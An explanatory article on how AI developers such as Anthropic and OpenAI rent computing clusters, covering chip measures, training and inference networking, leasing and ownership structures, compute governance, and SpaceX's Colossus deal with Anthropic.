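# How AI Developers Rent Large Computing Clusters They Do Not Own

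## What it means to rent an AI cluster

Companies that develop large AI models do much of their computing on machines owned by other companies. In May 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, agreed to use the entire capacity of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. The chips belong to SpaceXAI, the AI arm of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, whose model Grok competes with Claude. Musk had called Anthropic "evil" three months earlier, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic*. The site has over 220,000 AI chips and more than 300 megawatts of capacity, according to Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*, and Anthropic planned to use it to serve paying subscribers. Why would a company rent a whole data centre to a competitor, and why would the competitor run its main product there?

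### Chips, clusters and models

Compute is the processing capacity that AI models need, and most of it comes from GPUs (graphics processing units). Engineers first designed these chips to draw images, but they also suit neural networks because they perform many simple calculations at the same time. Nvidia makes most GPUs. Anthropic uses Nvidia's GPUs as well as Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium, which do the same job.

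Since chips differ in speed, analysts often count them in H100-equivalents, after a widely used Nvidia model. *AI Chip Owners*, by the research group Epoch AI, divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of an H100, then multiplies by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as about 2.3 million. Colossus 1 has about 276,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026). This is more than its number of chips because some 30,000 of them are a newer, faster type.

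A cluster is a large group of AI chips connected by a fast network so that they can work together on one task. The task may be training, which produces a model, or inference, which runs the finished model to answer requests. A trained model is stored as a set of numbers called weights, often hundreds of billions of them, so anyone who copies the weights has the model.

The usual measure of a training run is its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. A common rule of thumb for estimating this total is to multiply six by the number of weights and by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took around 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that a 2024 iPad Pro would need about 400,000 years to perform that many.

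Inference takes far less computing per request than training a model does, but requests arrive continuously. OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute to serve users and about half for research and development, including training, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

### Why training needs a fast network and inference does not

The simplest way to divide a training run is data parallelism. Each group of chips holds a copy of the model and processes a different share of the text. It then computes a gradient, a list of the directions in which small changes to each weight would reduce the model's errors. The groups combine their gradients, apply the same update to every copy and start the next step. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical ten-gigawatt run in which this cycle repeats 1.8 million times,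 at a little under five seconds each.

The gradients take up about as much space as the model, and the standard method of combining them sends roughly twice that volume over every participant's link. If the gradients total 20 gigabytes, each link has to carry about 40 gigabytes. At 300 megabits per second, a good home connection, that takes about 18 minutes. At 400 gigabits per second, the speed of one port in a modern AI server, it takes 0.8 seconds. Large models also need to be split across chips, with different layers or parts of one layer on different chips, and these chips exchange data many times within a single training step.

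Distance adds delay even on good equipment. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes the network that Meta built to join more than 100,000 GPUs across neighbouring buildings. A message between GPUs in nearby racks takes 7 times as long as one between GPUs in the same rack. A message to another zone of the building takes 15 times as long, and one to another building takes 30 times as long. Engineers therefore keep the chips that exchange the most data closest together.

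No copy can start the next step until all have finished the current one, so a single faulty chip can stall the whole run. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) note in *Agora* that Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, while training its Llama 3 405B model on 16,384 GPUs. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, a run across all of Colossus 1 would be interrupted about every 14 minutes. Operators cope by saving the state of the run often, keeping spare machines ready and restarting automatically. These measures require one operator to control a stable pool of matching hardware, so a developer cannot assemble such a cluster from whatever chips happen to be free. Avraham and colleagues write that a developer has to rent a cluster from a company that has built one, or build its own.

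Researchers are loosening these constraints. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google's Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026) splits a run into several "learners" that train independently and merge their results in the background, without waiting for any that have failed. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips, a run with 16 learners spent 86% of its time on useful work, compared with 40% for a conventional run that could drop failed hardware. The simulation assumed that each chip fails once a year, about six times the rate that Meta's figures imply. Epoch AI's ten-gigawatt run is spread over 23 sites along 4,800 kilometres of dedicated fibre, and the network adds less than 1% to construction costs. Both schemes reduce the need for a single building, but they still require very large data centres under common control.

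Avraham and colleagues trained a model with 8.6 billion weights on 500 billion tokens over the ordinary internet. About 330 contributed machines, mostly with consumer GPUs, joined and left over the 40 days of training, which ran at 63% of the efficiency of a conventional cluster. By the rule of thumb above, the run used about 2.6 × 10²² operations, roughly one twenty-thousandth of Grok 4's total. The compute used in training of this kind is growing around twentyfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale*, while that of the largest conventional runs is growing about fivefold. At those rates, closing a gap of that size would take about seven years, which fits Epoch AI's view that internet-based developers are unlikely to gather frontier amounts of compute this decade.

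Inference is much easier to spread across locations than training. One copy of a large model may need a few dozen chips with good links between them, but separate copies don't need to exchange data, so a developer can place them in different cities or with different suppliers. Distance from the user also hardly matters, because a signal takes about 12.5 milliseconds to travel from Texas to New York, while a model takes on the order of ten seconds to write a thousand words.

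A training run using conventional methods needs one large block of matching chips for weeks or months, while inference can run on several smaller blocks, even if they contain different kinds of chip. A cluster that can handle training can generally handle inference too. SpaceXAI's *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (2026) advertises Colossus 1 for both, so the hardware alone does not determine which one a tenant uses it for.

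### Why developers rent

The best-known independent AI developers normally rent their computing hardware. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory can use their parent companies' hardware. Before SpaceX acquired it, xAI was the only major company devoted mainly to AI models that owned most of its compute. The hyperscalers, which are the biggest cloud and internet companies, own most AI compute. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*.

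Developers rent clusters partly because building them takes so much capital. Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of Colossus 1 at $12.9 billion, and that of OpenAI's much larger Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at $32 billion when complete. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) points out that the largest developers now plan infrastructure worth tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, well beyond their current profits. A tenant can pay for the capacity out of revenue over several years while someone else raises the capital.

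Time matters as much. Abilene takes around two years to build, and in the United States a request to connect 200 megawatts or more to the grid takes over 55 months. Some builders avoid this wait by generating power on site with gas turbines. xAI did so in Memphis, where it also converted an existing factory. According to Epoch AI's timeline, work started in April 2024 and 100,000 H100-equivalents were in place by September, which was exceptionally fast. Young companies face a further obstacle, because a utility that builds new power lines for a customer wants to be sure the customer will still exist when the bills are due. Epoch AI thinks this is probably one reason OpenAI and Anthropic have relied on larger partners to build for them.

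Demand for AI has also been hard to forecast. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that revenue and usage grew at an annualized rate of 80 times in the first quarter of 2026, when the company had planned for 10 times. Most software can absorb a surge in use at little extra cost, but an interviewee in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* explains that ten times the use costs an AI provider roughly ten times as much. As usage surged, Anthropic's customers ran into usage limits and outages. A data center opening in two years would have been too late to relieve that shortage, whereas Colossus 1 was already running and Anthropic expected access within the month.

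Developers who rent still have to forecast demand. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) explains that developers often have to commit to capacity before they know how many customers will want it, and that too much capacity reduces profit while too little drives customers to a competitor. A rental market can move capacity from a company that overestimated demand to one that underestimated it.

### What the owner gains

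SpaceX had overestimated how much computing capacity it would need, at least at this site. Harrison Rolfes of the data firm PitchBook told Axios that Colossus 1 had more capacity than Grok's users ever needed. SpaceX was reportedly using only 11% of its chips' potential, though it is unclear how much of the shortfall came from weak demand and how much from inefficient operation. The company was about to offer its shares to the public, and with a tenant it could show investors rental income instead of a possible write-off of billions of dollars. It could continue its own AI work at a separate site, Colossus 2.

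*Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the capefearadvisors newsletter, reports that SpaceX's prospectus records payments of $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for capacity in two clusters. That is $15 billion a year, more than Epoch AI's estimate of what Colossus 1 cost to build, although the payments also cover the second cluster and SpaceX has to pay running costs.

Amazon, Microsoft and Google have established businesses renting out machines, and Oracle uses its AI chips mainly for this purpose. Like SpaceX, these companies give up the use of any chip while a tenant is using it. An owner with its own AI laboratory may therefore be equipping a rival. Renting out chips makes sense while the owner has some to spare, and Axios doubts that Musk would have agreed to it if xAI had faced the demand that Anthropic did.

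### Compute governance

Governments are interested in the same machines because they offer a point at which to observe or regulate AI development, an approach called compute governance. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest early statement of the idea. It argues that the other ingredients of AI are hard to control because data, algorithms and trained models are information, which people can copy at almost no cost. Chips are physical objects, and large numbers of them need buildings and power supplies that are hard to hide. A regulator can count them and measure their speed, and whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. Very few companies can make the most advanced chips, so regulators have few places to watch.

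Sastry and colleagues argue that these properties would let a government do three things. It could see who is developing what, for instance by requiring reports of large training runs. It could influence who gets compute, through subsidies or export controls. It could also enforce rules by cutting off developers that break them. The United States has already done some of this. It has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and in 2023 President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to notify the government of training runs above 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

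The approach has well-known weaknesses, most of which Sastry and colleagues raise. The amount of compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and better algorithms keep lowering the amount needed for a given ability. Some dangerous models, in biology for example, may need little compute. Reports on who has which chips would attract spies, and licensing could protect the largest companies from competition. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) judges controls inside the chips feasible in principle but "unevenly mature in practice".

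Renting raises a different difficulty because one party has the chips and another has the model. Sastry and colleagues recognise that most developers rent, and they observe that finding a data centre does not reveal which models run there. They say that learning this would require the data centre's owner to monitor and report on what customers run, which would reduce customers' privacy. Whether providers can or should do that is a separate question.

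Executive Order 14110 required developers to report large training runs, and it required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second to report the cluster. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1 can perform about 5.5 × 10²⁰. If the order were still in force, SpaceX would have to report the cluster, and Anthropic would have to report any sufficiently large model it trained there. SpaceX can switch the machines off, while Anthropic decides what the model learns and whom it serves, so a rule that covered only one of them would miss part of what happens on the cluster.

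## The forms of access without ownership

A company that "has" a cluster may own the site and its power supply, own the chips, operate the machines, or use them. Google does all four when it trains Gemini on its own TPUs in its own data centres. At almost every cluster that OpenAI and Anthropic use, other companies fill most of the first three roles, and often several companies split them.

### Site, chips, operation and use

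The owner of a site holds the land and buildings, and usually the cooling equipment, substation and grid connection. A different company may own the power supply. In October 2025 xAI was preparing Colossus II, its second large data centre in Memphis. Wallstreetcn's *Musk's "Financial Skills"* (2025) reported that xAI would not at first own the chips planned for the site, or control the gas plant powering it. A tenant can also bear the cost of a power supply without owning it. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) reported that Anthropic will pay for the fuel at some planned sites that have their own gas-fired generators. Anthropic has also guaranteed up to $500 million of a power contract for a colocation provider, which rents space, electricity and cooling to the owners of computers.

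The owner of the chips holds legal title to them but may never visit the site where they run. It can sell or borrow against them, and it normally gets them back when a lease ends.

The operator keeps the machines running. Its staff replace failed parts, update the software built into the hardware, maintain the network and decide which machines go to which customer. Running the building is a separate job, so a landlord's engineers may look after power and cooling while another company's engineers look after the computers inside.

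The user decides what the machines compute, including which models and data to load and whether to run training or inference. A developer with many suppliers needs its own software to do this. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent years building an "orchestration layer" that assigns work to Amazon's, Google's, Nvidia's and AMD's chips across its suppliers. This software lets Anthropic direct the work done in a supplier's data centre while the supplier runs the hardware.

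Contracts for computing capacity come in two legal kinds, services and leases. Under US accounting rules, a contract contains a lease if the customer controls an identified asset for a period of time. Control means that the customer receives nearly all the asset's economic benefit and decides how and for what purpose to use it. If the supplier can swap in other machines whenever that suits it, there is no identified asset, and the customer is buying a service. Anthropic reports the two kinds separately in the prospectus for its planned share offering. According to Global Data Center Hub, Anthropic had about $265.6 billion of minimum purchase commitments and about $321.4 billion of leases that had yet to start at the end of June 2026. It spent $482 million on its own property and equipment in the first half of the year.

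### Cloud services, from shared machines to a whole site

In an ordinary cloud service, the provider owns and operates the chips and sells access to them. The customer orders an amount of capacity, and the provider usually chooses the machines. Anthropic uses Google's TPUs this way, as well as Trainium chips from Amazon, which it calls its "primary training partner and cloud provider". These arrangements are much larger and longer than a small firm's rental of a few servers. Amazon's Project Rainier, a collaboration with Anthropic, has hundreds of thousands of chips in several American data centres, and Anthropic's current agreement with Amazon runs to 2036.

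Developers also buy cloud capacity at short notice. The developer and the provider have the same roles as under a multi-year contract, but the commitment is shorter. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026. The company told investors that it currently pays significantly more for this capacity than it does for comparable capacity under multi-year contracts.

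Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in 2019, when it invested $1 billion in the company. In January 2025 Microsoft gave up exclusivity over new capacity but kept a right of first refusal, so OpenAI could use other suppliers if Microsoft declined to provide what it needed. Microsoft gave up that right in October 2025, when OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. OpenAI also signed contracts with Oracle, Amazon and CoreWeave that year.

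The Oracle contract shows that providing one cloud service can involve several companies. At Abilene, the first site of OpenAI's Stargate programme, a developer named Crusoe built the data centre and owns it together with investment firms. Oracle rents the buildings from Crusoe, installs Nvidia chips and sells the capacity to OpenAI. OpenAI deals with Oracle for all of this, as it would with any other cloud provider.

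Anthropic is the only customer at Colossus 1, but its contract is of the same type. *SpaceX*, by robonomics, quotes SpaceX's prospectus, which describes "Cloud Services Agreements" with Anthropic that cover GPUs, ordinary processors, storage and networking at both Colossus sites. SpaceX still operates the machines, and Anthropic uses them without owning anything there.

Exclusive use also applies only to the facilities that the contract covers, so a claim that a developer has exclusive use of a cluster means little without the name of the building. Fortune (2026) reports that SpaceX agreed, within weeks of the Anthropic deal, to provide Google with about 110,000 GPUs from the Colossus complex. Anthropic is therefore the sole customer at Colossus 1 but one of several in the complex as a whole.

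### Neoclouds

Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, Lambda and Nscale, are newer companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. Their contracts resemble those of Amazon or Google, since they supply and run the chips, but they have fewer other sources of income. They often borrow money to buy the chips, with the chips and their customers' contracts as collateral.

Anthropic has large contracts with two neoclouds, Nscale and Lambda. Nscale is to supply systems built on Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips until 2033, and Lambda is to supply Nvidia GPUs until 2034, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Most of the Lambda contract depends on whether Lambda can secure a lease on a building in time. If it does, Lambda will be a tenant in the building where it supplies Anthropic, much as Oracle is at Abilene. Some neoclouds own their data centres, but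 a developer that signs with one that leases may depend on a landlord with which it has no contract.

### Chips leased from a financing company

In the arrangements above, the supplier of the chips also runs them. A developer can instead lease chips directly, and the owner may be a company that exists only to hold them. Anthropic's TPU leases are the largest current case. Google designs TPUs with Broadcom, an American chip company that also sells complete racks of them. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* and Tom's Hardware describe the leases as agreements with Broadcom.

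Epoch AI traced the first $35 billion of this equipment and found that an intermediary called AI XPV Platform buys the racks and leases them to Anthropic. Anthropic first commits to a five-year lease. AI XPV Platform then borrows from investors against that commitment to buy the racks, and Anthropic's rent repays the loans. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can recover money from the racks, and Broadcom has promised to cover part of any remaining loss.

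AI XPV Platform is a special purpose vehicle, a company created for one transaction or a set of similar ones. Keeping the racks, the lease and the debt in a separate company lets lenders see exactly what they are lending against. The legal owner of a very large fleet of AI chips therefore has no AI business. The lenders release money as the racks arrive, in about 16 stages over a little more than a year.

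The same model is spreading. The investment firm Apollo (2026), which led the lending, announced the platform in June as a way to supply several AI laboratories with more than 20 gigawatts of capacity through 2028. In October the investment firm Blackstone and a group of banks agreed to finance another new company, which will buy $63 billion of Broadcom chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic from 2027, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. The two deals total $98 billion, but Tom's Hardware puts the rent on all of Anthropic's Broadcom leases at about $161 billion before interest, so there may be other owners not yet known.

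For the TPU racks that Epoch AI traced, Anthropic's lessor is the financing company. Broadcom sells the equipment and guarantees much of the debt, so it is only loosely accurate to say that Anthropic leases its TPUs from Broadcom.

### Leased chips in someone else's building

A chip lease does not include a building or staff, so Anthropic arranges these separately through a programme called Anthropic Direct. According to Global Data Center Hub's summary of the prospectus, Anthropic leases the chips itself and places them in dedicated facilities that others operate on its behalf. The first opened in 2026. Forlini adds that Anthropic's partners find the land, secure the power and run the data centres.

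This arrangement lets Anthropic choose the building and the chips separately, whereas a cloud contract combines them. Anthropic can commit to a building early, because buildings and power connections take years to complete, and choose the chips closer to the opening date. It then has separate agreements for the racks and the space. The Broadcom leases run for five years, while some power and facility agreements run for 20, so one building may house several generations of chips.

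Epoch AI's account of five data centres for Anthropic shows how the roles are divided. The neocloud Fluidstack arranges the sites, but here it supplies space and services rather than its own chips. At each site, a separate project company borrows money, builds the data centre and owns it. Fluidstack rents the finished capacity from the project company, and Anthropic rents it from Fluidstack. At one of the five sites, Lake Mariner, the project companies belong to the developer TeraWulf, which provided the site and the power. Fluidstack's lease there runs for an initial ten years. Google has agreed to support the rent if Fluidstack stops paying, and may then take over the lease. In return, Google received rights to buy TeraWulf shares.

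Who operates the machines at these sites is less clear than who owns them. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, lists Fluidstack, with a question mark, as the company that installs and runs the chips, networks and storage. Epoch AI writes that Anthropic pays Fluidstack for "deployment and operating services", and Global Data Center Hub reports that the prospectus names a Fluidstack company as a provider of operations services. Both statements support Lockwood's guess, but neither shows where Fluidstack's work ends, for instance whether its engineers or Anthropic's control the software that manages each server. That boundary matters more to a model's security than who owns the building.

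Under the programme, Anthropic gains more say over the design of the buildings and the choice of chips, but in the structures that Epoch AI traced, project companies own the buildings and AI XPV Platform owns the racks. Some descriptions give the impression that Anthropic is becoming an owner. Anthropic announced the Fluidstack sites in 2025 as a $50 billion investment in data centres custom-built for its work, and Forlini describes Anthropic Direct as "essentially standing up its own data centers".

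Forlini reports that one aim of the programme is to reduce Anthropic's dependence on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all compete with it. The Fluidstack sites only partly achieve this. Google no longer runs the machines, but they contain its chips, and Google could become the tenant at Lake Mariner if Fluidstack defaulted.

### Joint ventures

In a joint venture, two or more partners own a company together. This suits a developer that wants a share in a site without paying for all of it. Meta's Hyperion data centre, under construction in Richland Parish, Louisiana, is the largest example so far in which the main user is also a part-owner. It may eventually draw up to five gigawatts.

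In October 2025 Meta placed the Hyperion campus in a joint venture with funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital. The funds hold 80% and Meta holds 20%. A financing company called Beignet Investor, which holds the funds' share, raised about $27 billion from bond investors. The venture owns the buildings and the long-lasting power and cooling equipment. Meta manages construction and will rent the completed buildings on four-year leases that it can extend. Meta also supplies and runs the servers, which are not part of the venture.

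Hyperion's investors own most of the building but none of the chips, almost the reverse of AI XPV Platform, whose investors have financed the chips but none of the buildings. Meta owns only a fifth of the Hyperion site, but it still controls the computing because it owns, operates and uses the machines.

A partnership with investors does not always give the developer a share. In August 2026 Anthropic, Macquarie Asset Management and GIC, which manages Singapore's foreign reserves, announced a strategic partnership to build data centres for Anthropic through a company called Theseus Infrastructure. According to Macquarie (2026), Macquarie's funds and GIC will own the company, which will develop and operate the facilities and lease them to Anthropic. On the published terms, Anthropic will also have influence over the choice of sites. The owners will provide most of the equity for each project,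 but the announcement does not identify the source of the rest or the owner of the chips.

The name Stargate causes similar confusion. CNA describes it as a $500 billion plan whose costs OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the Emirati investor MGX expect to share, but a company that helps pay for the programme does not necessarily own a given building or rack. Ownership at Abilene involves Crusoe, which is not one of the four.

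### Colossus II: an owner that is also a tenant

SpaceX itself leases, rather than owns, some of the chips at Colossus II. Forlini's statement that SpaceX owns the Nvidia GPUs it rents to Anthropic is therefore at best incomplete for that site.

Valor Compute Infrastructure, a fund run by the investment firm Valor Equity Partners, leases computing equipment to a subsidiary of xAI. In January, Apollo (2026) announced that it had led $3.5 billion of financing for the fund, which would spend $5.4 billion on the equipment, including Nvidia's GB200 chips. Apollo said the deal would support xAI's second data centre and that the equipment would be used to train and develop Grok. Nvidia is also an investor in the fund.

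Apollo's *VCI Asset Holdings 2*, a summary for investors, describes a deal of the same size from February 2026. A new special purpose vehicle buys GPUs directly from the manufacturer, using $3.5 billion of debt and $1.9 billion from Valor's investors. It leases them for five years to SpaceX, which acquired xAI that month and guarantees the payments. The lease is "triple net", so SpaceX pays for taxes, insurance and maintenance on top of the rent, and the owner has almost nothing to do with the equipment.

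JBizNews' *Musk Ally Gracias Poised for $100 Billion SpaceX Windfall* (2026), a small outlet's summary of SpaceX's prospectus, reports three such leases between October 2025 and April 2026, with payments totaling nearly $20 billion. World Auto Forum's *SpaceX reveals Musk company links, from Cybertrucks and jets to stock investments* gives the total as more than $20 billion. Both describe an unusual accounting treatment. According to JBizNews, SpaceX recorded about $9 billion of the obligations as debt because its auditor concluded that the xAI subsidiary had kept control of the GPUs and that Valor was in effect a lender.

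This follows a general accounting rule for sale and leaseback, in which a company sells an asset and rents it back. If control never passes to the buyer, the sale fails for accounting purposes, so the seller keeps the asset on its books and records the buyer's money as a loan. The rule can apply even when the buyer pays the manufacturer directly, if the tenant controlled the asset before the lease began.

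So two reasonable tests of ownership give different answers for the same chips. Valor's companies bought the chips and lease them out, so they are the owners in the ordinary legal sense. Under the accounting test, which looks at control, SpaceX never gave them up. Valor's founder, Antonio Gracias, sits on SpaceX's board, and JBizNews reports that Valor's entities hold about 7% of SpaceX's main class of shares. These ties give Valor reasons to avoid a dispute with SpaceX that an outside owner, which might one day want to take its chips back, would not have.

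Anthropic's contracts cover capacity at both Colossus 1 and Colossus II. Neither Apollo's announcements nor the accounts of the prospectus show which customers use which chips. If Anthropic uses some of the Valor chips, a Valor company holds title to them, an xAI subsidiary leases them, SpaceX guarantees the rent and sells the service, and Anthropic runs Claude on them.

The table below sets out who holds each role in the main cases.

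| Form | Case | Site and power | Chips | Operation | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cloud service | OpenAI at Abilene | Crusoe and investment firms | Oracle | Oracle | OpenAI |
| Exclusive use of a whole site | Anthropic at Colossus 1 | SpaceX | SpaceX | SpaceX | Anthropic |
| Neocloud contract | Anthropic and Lambda | Lambda's future landlord | Lambda | Lambda | Anthropic |
| Chips leased from a financing company | Colossus II | SpaceX, possibly with a separate power owner | Valor's companies, for some of the chips | SpaceX | SpaceX and its customers |
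| Leased chips in a third party's data centre | Anthropic Direct at Lake Mariner | TeraWulf's project companies | AI XPV Platform | Fluidstack, at least in part | Anthropic |
| Joint venture with the user | Meta's Hyperion | Blue Owl funds (80%) and Meta (20%) | Meta | Meta | Meta |
| Investor-owned partnership | Anthropic and Theseus | Macquarie funds and GIC | Not announced | Theseus runs the buildings | Anthropic |

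### Which party a rule about owners would reach

Suppose a government required the "owner" of every large AI cluster to register it and report what it was running. If "owner" meant the holder of legal title to the chips, the rule would apply to Valor's companies at Colossus II and AI XPV Platform at Lake Mariner. These companies could probably report the number, type and address of their chips, because their lenders need the same facts. They would not know directly what the chips compute. They could ask their tenants, but they could not check the answers they passed on to the government.

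A rule requiring the site's owner to report would work fairly well at Colossus II, where SpaceX also runs the machines. At Lake Mariner, it would apply to TeraWulf's project companies, which provide a building with power and cooling. Such a landlord can see how much electricity the racks use, but it has no more access to the models than an office landlord has to its tenants' files.

A test based on control would cover SpaceX at Colossus II, as the auditor's reasoning already does. It would be harder to apply at Lake Mariner, where Fluidstack's staff can presumably disconnect a rack but Anthropic decides what runs on it. A regulator would have to specify which kind of control counts.

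Executive Order 14110, since revoked, called for reports from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large enough cluster, instead of using the word "owner". That wording covers both a financing company that buys the chips and an operator that holds them. Two or three companies might therefore report the same machines, and a government that added up the reports would count those machines more than once unless each report identified the site. A cloud customer, such as Anthropic at Colossus 1, arguably does not acquire, develop or possess the cluster, so the wording may not cover it.

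Size thresholds also cause problems if they apply to each owner separately. Colossus 1 is about 5.5 times as fast as the order's threshold for a cluster. If six financing companies each owned an equal share of its chips, each share would come to about 92% of the threshold. The cluster would work as before, but no owner would have to report it. Conversely, a financing company with racks at several sites could exceed the threshold in total without owning a reportable cluster at any of them. Lawmakers could avoid both errors by measuring the connected machines at a site before asking who holds each role there.

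Valor's financing companies have title to their chips, but SpaceX has the chips in its building and runs them, so title alone does not let Valor keep others from using them. Unless the lease lets Valor intervene, it may be able to stop a computation only after SpaceX breaks the contract or the lease runs out. A rule meant to stop a dangerous training run would therefore have to apply directly to the operator, whatever it required of the owner.

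## The agreements to rent SpaceX's Colossus data centres

xAI built Colossus to train Grok, and for almost two years the site served only Musk's own companies. In May and June 2026 SpaceX, which had acquired xAI, agreed to rent computing capacity to Anthropic, Google and Reflection AI. By the autumn its AI business, which had lost $2.5 billion in the first three months of the year, was earning more than its rockets and satellites combined, mostly from rent.

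### From an empty factory to a SpaceX subsidiary

Musk founded xAI in 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the company started behind its competitors and needed a large cluster quickly. Building a new data centre would have taken 18 to 24 months, so xAI converted a disused Electrolux appliance factory in South Memphis, where Colossus began operating in July 2024. The site had 200,000 chips by February 2025, according to the Ukrainian report *Суперкомп'ютер Маска Colossus для ШІ запрацював на повну* by 24 Канал.

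The factory's grid connection supplied only 8 megawatts, so xAI brought in dozens of gas turbines. The company treated them as temporary equipment that needed no federal permit. Civil rights groups protested that the turbines worsened the city's air pollution, according to TAG24's *Anthropic teams up with Elon Musk's SpaceX to meet surging AI demand*. The local utility later supplied 150 megawatts and planned a second substation to supply another 150. Together, these would provide roughly the 300 megawatts that Anthropic now rents.

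In March 2025 xAI bought another site in Memphis, which became Colossus II. SpaceX and xAI merged in February 2026 in a deal valued at $1.25 trillion, according to Nairametrics' *SpaceX revenue jumps 161% to $14.58 billion* (2026).

The AI business has had several names since then. In May, Musk announced that xAI would stop being a separate company and become SpaceXAI, as The Insider's *Anthropic договорилась о сделке со SpaceX Илона Маска* reported. The subsidiary that signs the contracts with Anthropic is SpaceX.AI LLC, formerly X.AI LLC. By November, press reports were calling the division SpaceXSI.

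### Spare capacity

xAI used less than half of Colossus's capacity in 2025, according to internal documents that The New York Times described in November 2026. TechRadar's *'Sell compute because we can’t compete'* summarises that report.

The 11% figure mentioned earlier, reported by the news site The Information, instead measures FLOP utilisation, which is the number of operations that chips complete as a share of their theoretical maximum. Even a busy chip falls well short of 100% because it spends much of its time waiting for data, and rival laboratories reach about 40%. It is unclear from the published accounts whether the 11% includes idle chips. If it does, xAI could have reached that figure by running about 28% of its chips as efficiently as its rivals do. If it covers only chips in use, those chips ran much less efficiently than its rivals' chips.

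Demand for Grok was also weakening by the time SpaceX looked for a tenant. Downloads of the app fell from more than 20 million in January 2026 to about 8.3 million in April, according to Bug.hr's *SpaceX iznajmio Anthropicu cijeli Colossus 1*, a Croatian report. A controversy over sexualised images generated with Grok had inflated the January number, so the fall in downloads overstates the decline in demand. Daily users fell less, from 13.9 million to 12.2 million.

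SpaceX no longer needed Colossus 1 for training. Reuters reported in May that the company had moved this work to Colossus II. SpaceX's prospectus, which the software developer Willison (2026) quotes, confirms that Grok 5 was in training there.

### Mixed chips and links between sites

SpaceX had technical reasons to prefer the newer site. xAI had filled Colossus 1 with whatever Nvidia chips it could get at the time: about 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and either 20,000 or 30,000 GB200s. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* gives the lower GB200 figure, citing the South Korean investment bank Mirae Asset Securities, while robonomics gives the higher one. An H200 calculates as fast as an H100 but has more memory. The GB200 belongs to Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, and Epoch AI's total for the site implies that a GB200 is about 2.5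 times as fast as an H100.

The chips in a conventional training run start each step together, so a GB200 with the same share of the work as an H100 finishes in 40% of the time, then is idle until the H100 finishes. Engineers call this the straggler effect. The chips at Colossus 1, which include 30,000 GB200s, have the combined speed of 276,000 H100s, but in such a run they would do the work of only 230,000, a loss of about a sixth of the site's capacity.

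The mixture of chips within Colossus 1 can explain only a small part of the shortfall in utilisation, although Tom's Hardware presents it as the main cause of the 11% figure. Losing a sixth would reduce utilisation from 40% to about 33%. xAI could also have reduced the loss by giving the faster chips more text in each step, or by training one model on the older chips and another on the GB200s. Either remedy would have taken engineering work, since the software had to suit several kinds of chip.

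The mixture of chips wastes much more computing capacity when a training run extends to other sites. Bloomberg reported in June that SpaceX had planned to join three campuses into a single cluster, according to Bug.hr. The newer campuses use Blackwell chips. Colossus II has about 550,000 of them, according to robonomics, and together they would be as fast as nearly 1.4 million H100s. If SpaceX added Colossus 1 and gave every chip an equal share of the work, they would all be held to the pace of an H100. The enlarged cluster would then be only as fast as about 780,000 H100s, so SpaceX would finish sooner by leaving Colossus 1 out.

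*SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) also reports, from the same Bloomberg article, that SpaceX found data took too long to travel between Colossus 1 and the other two campuses, which are more than ten miles away. Distance alone seems unlikely to be the cause, because light crosses ten miles of optical fibre in about 0.08 milliseconds, and the ten-gigawatt training run that Epoch AI studied would span 4,800 kilometres. But that design relies on fast, dedicated fibre, and Colossus 1 had an ageing network. Software that exchanges data between sites many times in each step would also add far more delay than software that does so once.

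None of this matters much for inference, because a developer can run each copy of its model on chips of one type, and no copy has to wait for another. Suppose a copy on GB200s can answer 25 requests in the time that a copy on H100s answers 10. The developer's software sends the GB200 copy 2.5 times as many requests, and both copies stay busy. Slow links to the other campuses do no harm because each copy fits inside one building. The developer has to adapt its model to each type of chip, but Anthropic already ran Claude on Amazon's and Google's chips as well as Nvidia's. Anthropic's compute chief, Tom Brown, wrote in May that the company would use Colossus for inference, according to *Anthropic Is Paying SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month for AI Compute* (2026).

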